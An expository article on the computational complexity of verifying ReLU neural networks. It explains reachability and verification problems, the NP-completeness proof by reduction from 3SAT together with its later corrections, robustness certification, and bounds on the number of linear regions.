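# The computational complexity of verifying neural networks over continuous inputs

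## What it means to verify a network on infinitely many inputs

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove that it gives acceptable outputs on every input in a stated set. The inputs are usually real numbers, such as a distance, a speed or the brightness of a pixel. There are infinitely many real numbers between any two, so a test suite of any size leaves almost all inputs untested. Engineers had run ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, through 1.5 million simulated encounters, for example. When a prototype replaced the system's lookup table with neural networks, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this kind of testing could not prove the networks free of faults.

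Programs that produce such proofs exist. How much computation they need depends on the network's size and shape, the function its units apply, the arithmetic used and the exact question. Computational complexity theory, which ranks problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, makes this dependence precise.

### Networks and their linear pieces

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Every layer except the last (the hidden layers) then applies a fixed function, the activation function, to each entry separately. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ for the multiply-and-add steps and σ for the activation function. A network with two hidden layers then computes

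f = T₃ ∘ σ ∘ T₂ ∘ σ ∘ T₁,

which one reads from right to left, and a deeper network continues in the same way. The steps T are affine, meaning linear apart from the added constant; verification papers often just say "linear", and the looser word does no harm here.

The most common activation function in the networks that verifiers study is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU that receives a positive number outputs it unchanged and is "on"; a ReLU that receives a negative number outputs 0 and is "off". The activation pattern of an input specifies which of the network's ReLUs are on and which are off for that input. For all inputs with the same pattern, the network computes a single affine map, because each ReLU either always leaves the number it receives unchanged or always replaces it with 0. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with finitely many affine pieces.

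The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three ReLUs each. The network computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). Its first layer consists of ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), so the pattern "on, on, off" in that layer means that x and y are both positive. The same pattern in the second layer adds the condition y > x. The network outputs −x on the resulting wedge of the plane. Six ReLUs allow 64 combined patterns, but only seven occur for any input, and the network computes only three different affine functions across those seven.

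Authors differ on whether a ReLU that receives exactly 0 counts as on or off. Stargalla and colleagues count it as off, whereas Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, count it as on. The ReLU outputs 0 either way, so the choice can change the number of patterns but not the network's output.

### Input regions, output regions and two problems

The input region X is the set of inputs a question ranges over. Usually it is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, or some other set that finitely many linear inequalities describe. The output region is the set of all outputs the network produces on X:

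f(X) = { f(x) : x in X }.

*Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) defines the output reachable set as all the outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs. It defines a network as safe exactly when every output in that set is permitted.

Two problems follow, and each is the other's complement.

- **Reachability problem.** Given a network f, an input region X and a set U of outputs, is there an x in X with f(x) in U? The set U is usually the forbidden one.
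- **Verification problem.** Given f, X and a set S of permitted outputs, does f(x) lie in S for every x in X?

If U contains exactly the outputs that S leaves out, the two questions have opposite answers. Sälzer and Lange specify the details needed for a complexity result. All weights and biases are rational numbers, and X and U are each defined by a conjunction of linear inequalities with rational constants, so a point belongs to the set only if it satisfies all of them. When several inequalities define the permitted set, an output is forbidden if it breaks any of them. The forbidden set is then a union of half-spaces rather than a single conjunction, so verification uses one reachability query per inequality. The property holds if the answer to every query is no.

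### Small changes to an image

Much of the interest in verification comes from image classifiers, which can change their answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the best score. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ. Here ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest difference between x and x′ in any single coordinate, so each pixel can change by up to δ in either direction, independently of the others.

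For an image with pixel values x₁, …, xₘ, the permitted perturbations are thus the points x′ with

xᵢ − δ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + δ for every i.

If each pixel of an image may change by at most a fixed amount, the allowed inputs form a box. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, so 1,568 linear inequalities describe its box completely, two per pixel. (If pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, the result is a smaller box.) Linear inequalities also describe the forbidden outputs. Suppose the network labels the original image "3" because that class has the highest score. A perturbed image causes an error if, say, the score for "8" is at least the score for "3", which is one linear inequality between two outputs. With ten classes, certifying robustness at this image takes nine reachability queries, one per rival class.

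Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, treat robustness certification as reachability from a box. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) credits earlier work with the general result that every local robustness query reduces to a reachability query. Reachability also covers questions that don't involve perturbing a known input. For example, one property of the ACAS Xu networks is that they never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. This property covers a wide set of flight situations that is not centered on a reference input. A robustness certificate for an image does not show that the original label was right, and it typically does not cover a rotated copy of the image, because rotation changes many pixels by a large amount and so moves the image outside the box.

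### A network one can check by hand

Take one input x between −1 and 1 and two outputs,

y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x).

In Katz and colleagues' running example, the hidden layer is the same pair of ReLUs. The input region [−1, 1] contains uncountably many points, but the network treats them in only two ways.

When x is between 0 and 1, the output is (x, 0), which traces the line segment from the origin to (1, 0). When x is between −1 and 0, the output is (0, −x), which gives the segment from the origin to (0, 1). The output region is the union of these two segments, an L shape with its corner at the origin.

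The L is not convex. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points. Here (1, 0) and (0, 1) are outputs, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is not, because one of the two coordinates is always zero. The same thing happens in larger networks. Xiang and colleagues show that a layer of ReLUs turns a region with flat sides into a union of such regions that is in general not convex.

Now suppose the network's two outputs are forbidden from both being at least 0.4. To check whether any input violates this, we can write a small system of inequalities for each linear piece.

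- On the piece 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 the conditions become x ≥ 0.4 and 0 ≥ 0.4. The second is false for every x.
- On the piece −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 they become 0 ≥ 0.4 and −x ≥ 0.4. The first is false for every x.

Neither system has a solution, so no input in the interval reaches the forbidden set. These two checks give an exact answer for all of the infinitely many inputs in the interval.

A cruder method would have failed to prove this property. Each output ranges from 0 to 1, so tracking the two ranges separately gives the full unit square, which contains the point (0.4, 0.4). The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the smallest convex set containing the L, and it also contains that point, because 0.4 + 0.4 is less than 1. The triangle would be enough to prove the property if the threshold were 0.6, but not at 0.4, although the property is true in both cases. A program that reasons this way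 is an incomplete verifier, which means its proofs are valid but it may fail to prove a property that holds. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds an input that violates it.

### Finitely many pieces, but how many?

The hand calculation generalises to any ReLU network. The procedure goes through every way of setting the ReLUs on or off. For each setting, it combines the linear inequalities that make the setting occur with those that define the input region and the forbidden outputs. Linear programming, the standard method for systems of linear inequalities, decides in polynomial time whether such a system has a solution. If any of the systems has a solution, that solution contains an input that violates the property; otherwise, the property holds. The procedure always stops, because a network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ settings.

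An infinite input region therefore does not make the problem undecidable. The difficulty comes from the 2ⁿ combinations of on and off for n ReLUs, and the continuum of inputs contributes little to it. Each of the prototype ACAS Xu networks has 300 ReLUs, which is tiny by modern standards, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues report that the plain case-by-case approach shows this exponential growth in practice as well as in theory, and that it works only for very small networks. Sälzer and Lange show that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed constant, reachability takes only polynomial time, however many inputs the network has and however many digits its weights have.

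Most of the conceivable settings never occurred in the example of Stargalla and colleagues, but in other networks the number that occur can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose k copies of the two-output network are placed side by side, each with its own input. The combined network has 2k ReLUs, and every choice of signs for the k inputs gives a different activation pattern, so at least 2ᵏ patterns occur. With thirty inputs, that is already more than a billion. This network is still trivial to verify if the forbidden set limits each output separately, because each copy can be checked on its own. The number of pieces measures how much work enumeration takes. Whether a cleverer method can always avoid enumeration is a separate question, which complexity classes are used to address.

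### The complexity classes

Complexity is measured as a function of the length of the input description. For verification, this description consists of the weights, biases and inequalities, written in binary. It does not list the points of the input region; a box, for example, is described by two numbers per coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines the worst-case time of a program at length n as the largest number of steps it takes on any description of that length. According to the encyclopedia, sixty binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds, so a program that counts up to a number in its input can take exponentially long relative to the length of that input.

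A reduction from one problem to another is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns each instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer. A fast method for the second problem then gives a fast method for the first. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

| Class | What belongs to it | What this implies for running time |
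|---|---|---|
| P | Yes/no questions that some program settles in about nᵏ steps at most, for a fixed k | Polynomial |
| NP | Questions where every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time | Exponential at worst, by trying every certificate; nobody knows a polynomial method for the complete problems |
| coNP | Questions where every "no" has such a certificate | As for NP |
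| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | "Is there a y such that every z passes a quick check?", with y and z short, or the same with "every" first | Exponential at worst, by trying all pairs; researchers expect the complete problems to be harder than NP |
| #P | Counting questions: how many valid certificates does an instance have? | Exponential by known methods; at least as hard as NP, because the count shows whether there are any |
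| PSPACE | Questions that a program settles in polynomial memory, however long it runs | Exponential at worst |
| EXPTIME | Questions that a program settles in 2^p(n) steps, for some polynomial p | Exponential; the complete problems provably have no polynomial method |
| NEXPTIME | Questions where every "yes" has a certificate of at most exponential length that a program can check in exponential time | Doubly exponential by trying every certificate; again provably no polynomial method for the complete problems |
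| coNEXPTIME | The same for every "no" | As for NEXPTIME |
| Existential theory of the reals | Do real numbers exist that satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities? | Exponential at worst; the complete problems are at least as hard as NP |
| Undecidable | Questions for which no program gives the right answer on every instance | No bound at all |

Reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete, by a proof that rewrites logic formulas as networks. Verification is the complement of reachability, so it is coNP-complete. A single input can prove that a property fails, and anyone can check it by running the network. When a property holds, nobody knows whether a comparably short proof always exists. If one always did, NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers think unlikely.

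The existential theory of the reals needs its own entry because a certificate must have a short description, and a real number may not have an obvious one. For example, the solutions of x² = 2 have infinitely many digits. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) places the class between NP and PSPACE and says that little more is known about its relation to the traditional classes. *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025) also describes its exact position as wide open. This difficulty does not arise for ReLU networks with rational weights. Sälzer and Lange prove that if such a network has a violating input, it has one whose coordinates are fractions of polynomial length.

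P lies inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, PSPACE inside EXPTIME, and EXPTIME inside NEXPTIME. Mathematicians have proved that P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME and NP strictly smaller than NEXPTIME, but whether P equals NP, for example, remains open. An NP-hardness result therefore rules out a polynomial-time method only if P and NP differ, whereas EXPTIME-hardness rules one out unconditionally. Undecidability is also unconditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) says that Gödel, Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that no computing device can solve some mathematical problems, even in principle.

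The length of a system's description can change a problem's complexity class even when the system stays the same. Bournez and colleagues study a ReLU network with four units per layer that repeatedly receives its own output as its next input. The problem is to decide whether the network's state enters a target region within T rounds. This is NP-complete if T is written as T tally marks, but NEXPTIME-complete if T is written in binary, because a short binary numeral can stand for an enormous number of rounds. Without a limit on the number of rounds, the problem is undecidable. Description length also matters in model checking of finite-state systems, where the polynomial-time algorithms assume that the input lists every state.

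### What worst-case hardness does and does not mean

NP-hardness of reachability means that, unless P equals NP, no program gives the correct answer in polynomial time on every instance. The result concerns an infinite collection of networks and properties of growing size, so it implies nothing about one particular network. A single network with a single property has no interesting complexity in the formal sense, because the answer is a fixed yes or no that some trivial program prints.

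Many instances may be easy. Katz and colleagues expected their algorithm to perform poorly in the worst case, but found that it performed reasonably well in practice because the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. A polynomial bound doesn't guarantee speed either, since a method that takes n¹⁰ steps is impractical for all but the smallest inputs.

Analyzing the average case requires a probability distribution over networks and properties, and it is unclear what distribution would represent the networks people train and the properties they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* mentions a common observation that worst-case complexity is often the more reliable measure of difficulty without fairly specific assumptions.

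Hardness also applies only to programs that always answer, are always right and are always fast. Practical tools relax one of these requirements. A complete verifier takes exponentially long on some instances. An incomplete verifier can stay fast because it may stop without an answer, as the triangle method does for the two-output network at a threshold of 0.4.

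## A logic formula rewritten as a ReLU network

Proving that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete requires showing that the problem is in NP and that it is NP-hard. The hardness proof reduces a logic problem known to be NP-complete to reachability. It converts a logic formula into a network that can reach a target output exactly when some assignment of truth values makes the formula true.

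Katz and colleagues stated the theorem in 2017, in an appendix to *Reluplex*. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange found a gap in each half of the proof, in both cases where it passes between real numbers and finite data. They closed both gaps and saw no reason to doubt the theorem itself. Their 2022 article extends the repair. Katz and colleagues meanwhile published an extended version of *Reluplex*, which, according to Sälzer and Lange, corrects the hardness half in a different way but leaves the membership half as it was.

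### A certificate of bounded length

The 2017 argument for membership in NP uses an algorithm that guesses an input, runs the network on it, and checks that the input lies in the input region and the output in the target set. Running the network takes time polynomial in the size of the network and the number of digits in the input.

The argument never bounds the number of digits in the guess. Restricting the guess to fractions doesn't help by itself, because the argument does not rule out a network whose only violating inputs are fractions with exponentially many digits. Sälzer and Lange add that without any bound on length, a computer cannot even carry out the step of guessing real numbers. The argument also doesn't depend on the units being ReLUs, so it would apply equally to a network that squares its input, where only an irrational input produces the target output 2.

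Their repair is to guess the activation pattern instead. Let z be the number that a given ReLU receives and h the number it outputs. The certificate contains one bit for each ReLU, and each bit stands for two linear conditions:

- on: z ≥ 0 and h = z;
- off: z ≤ 0 and h = 0.

Each z is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, which adds one linear equation per unit. These conditions and the inequalities for the input region and the target set form a linear program whose unknowns are the inputs and the values inside the network. The procedure that tries every on/off pattern solves one such program per pattern. The certificate is a pattern whose program has a solution. It has only one bit per ReLU and can be checked by solving one linear program, so the problem is in NP.

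The missing bound on the input then follows from a standard theorem, which states that a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one of polynomial length. Such a solution can be found by turning some of the inequalities into equations and solving them, so each coordinate is a ratio of two determinants whose entries come from the program. Therefore, if any input reaches the target, one with polynomially many digits does too. Guessing an input is a valid method after all, but proving this requires the argument about patterns.

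The same argument explains why reachability takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed constant. With no ReLUs there is one linear program to solve, and with ten there are at most 1,024, however many inputs the network has. The time remains polynomial even if the number of ReLUs grows logarithmically with the description length. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the NP procedure needs guessing for the ReLUs, not for the input values.

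Sälzer and Lange extend membership in NP to every piecewise linear activation function, with the certificate recording which piece each unit uses. Some of these functions jump at a breakpoint, which then belongs to only one of the two pieces, so the linear program needs a strict inequality there. They handle it with an extra variable that measures the margin by which the inequality holds. They also regard convolutional networks as a straightforward case, since convolution and pooling layers consist of piecewise linear units. The problem stays in NP even when the descriptions of the input region and target set use "or" and "not", because the certificate can record which alternative holds.

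Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers, gives another way to reach the result. A 0-1 variable represents whether each ReLU is on, and a large constant in the inequalities cancels the constraints for the case that does not apply. This translation requires a bound on each ReLU's input, which, as Sälzer and Lange point out, is only guaranteed in general if the input region bounds every coordinate. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a method that builds automata to read real numbers directly as infinite strings of binary digits. The method decides a richer language of properties but does not give an NP bound.

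### Clauses as sums

A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. A clause joins three literals with "or", and a 3SAT formula joins any number of clauses with "and". The 3SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. 3SAT is a standard NP-complete problem.

Sälzer and Lange illustrate the reduction with a formula of four variables and three clauses:

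(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

Each clause is false for exactly two of the 16 assignments. The first, for example, is false when X₀, X₁ and X₂ are all false, whatever X₃ is. No assignment makes two clauses false, so ten assignments satisfy the formula.

Katz and colleagues gave the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and built the rest from small components that they called gadgets:

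- not(x) = 1 − x;
- or(a, b, c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c);
- and, which adds up the outputs of all the clauses.

The target total is the number of clauses. The ReLU in the "or" gadget limits each clause's contribution to 1, however many of its literals are true. Without that limit, a clause with three true literals could make up for a clause with none. If every input is exactly 0 or 1, the total reaches the target if and only if the inputs encode a satisfying assignment.

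Only the "or" gadget contains a ReLU. In a layered network where every hidden unit is a ReLU, the other values have to pass through the hidden layers unchanged. Sälzer and Lange use two ReLUs for each value, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

### Keeping real inputs at 0 or 1

However, the inputs are real numbers, and no list of linear inequalities can restrict them to 0 and 1. Linear inequalities that must all hold define a convex set, so if they allow 0 and 1, they also allow ½.

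The reduction fails if inputs can be fractional. If every input is ½, every literal is also ½, negated or not, so the three literals in each clause add up to 1½. Every "or" gadget then outputs 1, and the network reaches its target for every formula, including unsatisfiable ones.

Katz and colleagues saw the need for a test on each input. They chose a small number ε, restricted x to the interval from 0 to 1, and added a gadget that computes

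ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε).

They required the gadget's output to lie between 0 and ε, and wrote that it was "straightforward to show" that this forces x to be within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange give the counterexample x = 2ε. If ε is 0.01, then x is 0.02, which is too far from 0 to count as false. The two ReLUs receive −0.01 and −0.97, so both output 0, and the gadget outputs 0, which is within the permitted range.

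The test accepts every x from 0 to 1 when ε is at most ½, because the gadget's output is largest at x = 0 and x = 1, where it equals ε, and falls to 0 in between. In particular, the input with ½ in every coordinate passes, so the network in the 2017 proof reaches its target for every starting formula.

The corrected gadget is

b(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

with the requirement that b(x) = 0. The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and ½. This distance equals ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1, so b(x) is zero at those two points and nowhere else on the real line. The input region no longer needs any limits. Apart from the constant at the end, this is the 2017 gadget with ε = ½, but the new condition requires the value that the two ReLUs have at the endpoints, whereas the old one accepted everything up to it.

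*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) also forces x to be 0 or 1, using the condition x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0. For x up to ½, the condition reduces to x = 0, and for larger x it reduces to 1 − x = 0, so x = 1. The paper uses this condition to turn logic formulas into benchmark networks for testing verifiers.

Converting between real numbers and truth values is also a problem in a separate hardness proof that Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska published in 2018. Their proof represents a truth value by the sign of a number. Sälzer and Lange object that two numbers with the same sign can have different signs after the same amount is added to each. For example, adding 2 to −3 and −1 gives −1 and 1.

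### Eleven ReLUs for three clauses

With the corrected gadget, the whole reduction fits into one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange merge each clause's "not" and "or" gadgets into a single ReLU that outputs 1 if all three literals are false and 0 if at least one is true. For the example formula, the three clause ReLUs are

- ReLU(1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂) for (X₀ or X₁ or X₂);
- ReLU(x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1) for (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂);
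- ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) for (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

In the second expression, each negated variable becomes 1 minus its value, which gives 1 − (1 − x₀) − x₁ − (1 − x₂) = x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1. The third works the same way.

Each variable also has the two ReLUs from the corrected gadget, ReLU(½ − xᵢ) and ReLU(xᵢ − ½). That makes eight ReLUs for the variables and three for the clauses, eleven in total. In general, a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m. The output is

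y = (sum of the variable ReLUs) − (sum of the clause ReLUs).

The input region is the box where every xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the target is y = n/2, which is 2 here. The table shows the network evaluated at four points.

| Input (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) | Variable ReLUs add up to | Clause ReLUs output | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1, ½) | 1½ | 0, 0, 0 | 1½ |
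| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The point (0, 1, 1, 0) encodes the assignment in which X₁ and X₂ are true and the other two variables are false. This assignment satisfies all three clauses, and the output reaches the target. At (0, 0, 0, 0), the clause (X₀ or X₁ or X₂) is false, so its ReLU outputs 1 and the total drops to 1. The point (0, 1, 1, ½) differs from the first only in its last coordinate. All the clause ReLUs still output 0, but the variable ReLUs for x₃ now contribute nothing, so the output is ½ below the target. The last row shows the counterexample to the 2017 construction, for which the output is 0.

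The same reasoning covers every formula. Inside the box, the two ReLUs for a variable add up to at most ½, and reach ½ only if that input is 0 or 1. The clause ReLUs can only reduce the total. So y is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Writing down the network takes polynomial time, which completes the proof that reachability is NP-hard.

If each clause contains three different variables, the network's maximum is n/2 when the formula is satisfiable and at most n/2 − 1 when it isn't. To prove the second bound, let δᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1 at any point in the box. The variable ReLUs add up to n/2 minus the sum of all the δᵢ. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that makes some clause false, so before rounding, each of that clause's three literals had a value equal to its variable's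 δ. The ReLU for that clause therefore outputs at least 1 minus those three values. Together, the sum of the δᵢ and this output reduce y by at least 1, so y is at most n/2 − 1. Because of this gap, the target y = n/2 could equally be y ≥ n/2 − ½.

### How little is enough for hardness

The construction needs only one hidden layer and one output, and the conditions on inputs and outputs each involve a single coordinate. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes the hardness of verification for networks of this shape as previously open. However, because of the gap of 1, Sälzer and Lange's network already seems to settle the question when the input region is a box and the permitted outputs are those up to a threshold. The 2024 theorem is more general because it covers every threshold and every input region that contains an open set (a small solid ball,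 for instance).

Verifying robustness is no easier. The box with every coordinate between 0 and 1 consists of all points within ½ of the center (½, …, ½) in each coordinate, so asking what the network can output on the box is the same as asking what it can output when a single reference input is perturbed. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) builds a similar network from a 3SAT formula, with output 0 at the center, and uses it to prove that certifying several kinds of robustness is coNP-complete.

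The weights can be simple too. Sälzer and Lange anticipated the objection that their networks depend on a particular mix of constants, −1, 0, ½ and 1, that real networks may not contain. They therefore proved a separate theorem: for any two positive rational numbers c and d, reachability is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d. The test on each input becomes

d − c·ReLU(−cx) − c·ReLU(dx) = 0,

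which holds only at x = 1/c, which stands for true, and at x = −d/c², which stands for false. With c = d = 1, the left side is 1 − |x|, and the two truth values are 1 and −1. Each variable has a second input that must equal the negative of the first, and this second input supplies the negated literals. The network needs other constants as well, and it produces them by repeatedly multiplying d by −c. All this takes eight layers and 2n + 1 outputs, so the theorem does not show that a network with one hidden layer remains hard with only three weight values. If the input conditions may link several inputs, even the two values −c and c are enough.

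Sälzer and Lange show that reachability stays NP-hard even if each ReLU receives only one variable, as long as the network may also contain units without an activation function. Each clause then has its own output, the sum of its three literals, which the target set requires to be at least 1. The ReLUs only force the inputs to be 0 or 1. This suffices because solving linear inequalities over unknowns that are 0 or 1 is already NP-hard. If every unit in the network is a ReLU, reachability is NP-hard with two inputs per unit.

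A narrow network can also encode a formula. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes an assignment in a single input, a number written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false" becomes 0.13 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The network outputs 0 for some number of this form exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Reachability can be decided in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, so a narrow network of this kind must become deeper as the formula grows, unless P equals NP.

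*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that verifying these hand-built networks remains hard when their parameters are randomly disturbed. Its reduction starts from a stronger theorem that Håstad proved in 2001, which makes it NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than nine-tenths of the clauses. This gap leaves a wide margin between the two answers. Each clause unit has at most three inputs, with weights between −1 and 1, so the network doesn't need extreme numbers. The result weakens the suspicion that the hardness depends on exact weights that training would never produce, but a disturbed version of a hand-built network is still very different from a trained one.

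### Short proofs of safety

Suppose the network is safe if y never reaches the target output n/2. The network for a formula is then safe exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, and so is verifying that a network is safe.

For the example formula, the point (0, 1, 1, 0) proves that the network is unsafe. If a formula is unsatisfiable, a proof that its network is safe has to rule out every point in the box. If such proofs always had polynomial length, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, so NP would equal coNP.

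Every safe ReLU network has a proof of safety that lists on and off cases for its ReLUs and gives a contradiction in each, like the two cases of the network checked by hand. Each additional ReLU can double the length of the list, but the list is often far shorter because one contradiction can rule out many on/off patterns at once.

The asymmetry also affects how far users can trust a verification program. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that users can easily confirm an input that triggers an error. A report that no error exists comes with no such input, so they propose that verifiers produce a proof that others can check.

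## Computing the exact output region of a network with few inputs

Checking the on/off patterns of a ReLU network answers a yes/no question about its outputs, and the same idea can produce the complete output region. Xiang and colleagues compute this region one layer at a time, splitting the set of possible values wherever a ReLU can be either on or off. The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces, which is far smaller than the number of conceivable on/off patterns when the network has few inputs and few layers.

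### Pushing a polyhedron through a layer

A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, such as a triangle in the plane or a box in any number of dimensions. An affine step turns one polyhedron into another. A layer of ReLUs generally does not, because it treats positive and negative numbers differently. Suppose that the numbers arriving at a layer of n ReLUs range over a polyhedron. Xiang and colleagues go through all 2ⁿ ways of marking each number as positive or non-positive. For each marking, the method

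1. cuts out the part of the polyhedron where the numbers have the marked signs, by adding one inequality per ReLU;
2. sets the non-positive coordinates of every point in that part to 0.

The program discards empty parts. Every other part yields a polyhedron, and the union of these polyhedra is the layer's output region. The program then passes each polyhedron through the next layer. After the last layer, it checks whether any polyhedron on its list overlaps the forbidden set. The list is exact, so an overlap proves that the network is unsafe, and finding none proves that it is safe.

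For example, suppose a layer applies a ReLU to each of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, which range over the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The two ReLUs split the triangle into four parts.

- Where both numbers are positive, the part is the small triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). It stays as it is.
- Where only z₁ is positive, setting z₂ to 0 flattens the part into the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0).
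- Where only z₂ is positive, the part becomes the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2).
- Where neither is positive, a whole square collapses to the point (0, 0).

The first layer's output region, with coordinates y₁ and y₂, is the small triangle with a spike along each axis. Suppose a second layer applies one ReLU to y₁ + y₂ − 1½. The sum y₁ + y₂ is at most 1 on the small triangle, so the ReLU is off there and the method doesn't split the triangle. Along each spike the sum runs from 0 to 2, so the method cuts both spikes where the sum equals 1½. The final output region is the interval from 0 to ½. Three ReLUs have eight possible on/off patterns, and six occur here.

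(The formula that Xiang and colleagues print for parts with mixed signs leaves out step 2, so taken literally it would let a ReLU output negative numbers. The derivation just before it includes the step, and so does their figure.)

### Why the answer itself can be too long

The list of polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. One example is a network made of k copies of the pair ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), each with its own input between −1 and 1. Each pair of outputs lies on an L shape, and 2ᵏ of the network's possible outputs have every pair equal to (1, 0) or (0, 1). Any two of these outputs differ in some pair, and at their midpoint that pair is (½, ½), which is not on the L. A convex piece of the output region can therefore contain at most one of them, so every list of convex pieces has at least 2ᵏ entries. Any algorithm that writes out such a list takes exponential time in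 the worst case.

This lower bound on computing the region holds whether or not P equals NP. Deciding a yes/no question about the region differs in this respect, because the answer is one bit however many pieces the region has.

The length of the description also depends on its format. The network and its input box together describe the output region exactly and briefly, but this description is of little use because checking whether the region contains a given point is itself a reachability problem. A short list can also be hard to compute. When a network has a single output and its input region is a box, the output region is an interval, because the network computes a continuous function, so two numbers describe it. The network that encodes a 3SAT formula has a single output, and computing the upper end of its interval determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

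### Counting the pieces

The k copies need k inputs to produce 2ᵏ pieces. When the number of inputs stays small, a single hidden layer cannot produce nearly as many.

A ReLU in the first hidden layer receives an affine function of the inputs and switches between on and off where this function is zero. With two inputs, the switching points form a straight line. The lines for all the ReLUs cut the plane into regions, and the activation pattern is constant inside each region. Suppose that k − 1 lines are already there and we draw another. It meets each earlier line at most once, so the earlier lines divide it into at most k stretches, and each stretch cuts one region in two. The k-th line therefore adds at most k regions. Starting from one region, n lines produce at most

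1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2.

For n = 50 this is 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276. The number of conceivable patterns is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

The argument carries over to d inputs, where each ReLU switches along a hyperplane, the d-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane. Let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can produce. The earlier hyperplanes divide the newest one into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) parts, and each part adds one region, so

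R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

Pascal's triangle follows the same rule, and the solution is a sum of its entries:

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The table gives the bound for one hidden layer of fifty ReLUs.

| Inputs | Largest possible number of regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
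| 10 | about 13 billion |
| 50 | 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵ |

The bound covers regions with an interior, meaning an area for two inputs or a volume for three. A few more patterns can occur on the boundaries. In the two-input example of Stargalla and colleagues, two of the seven patterns occur only on half-lines, which leaves five regions with an area. Stargalla and colleagues also found six definitions of a "linear region" in the literature, no two of them equivalent, which give 7, 5, 4 or 3 regions for this network. The differences hardly matter for verification, because a ReLU network is continuous, so a program that checks every region with an interior, including its edges, has checked every input.

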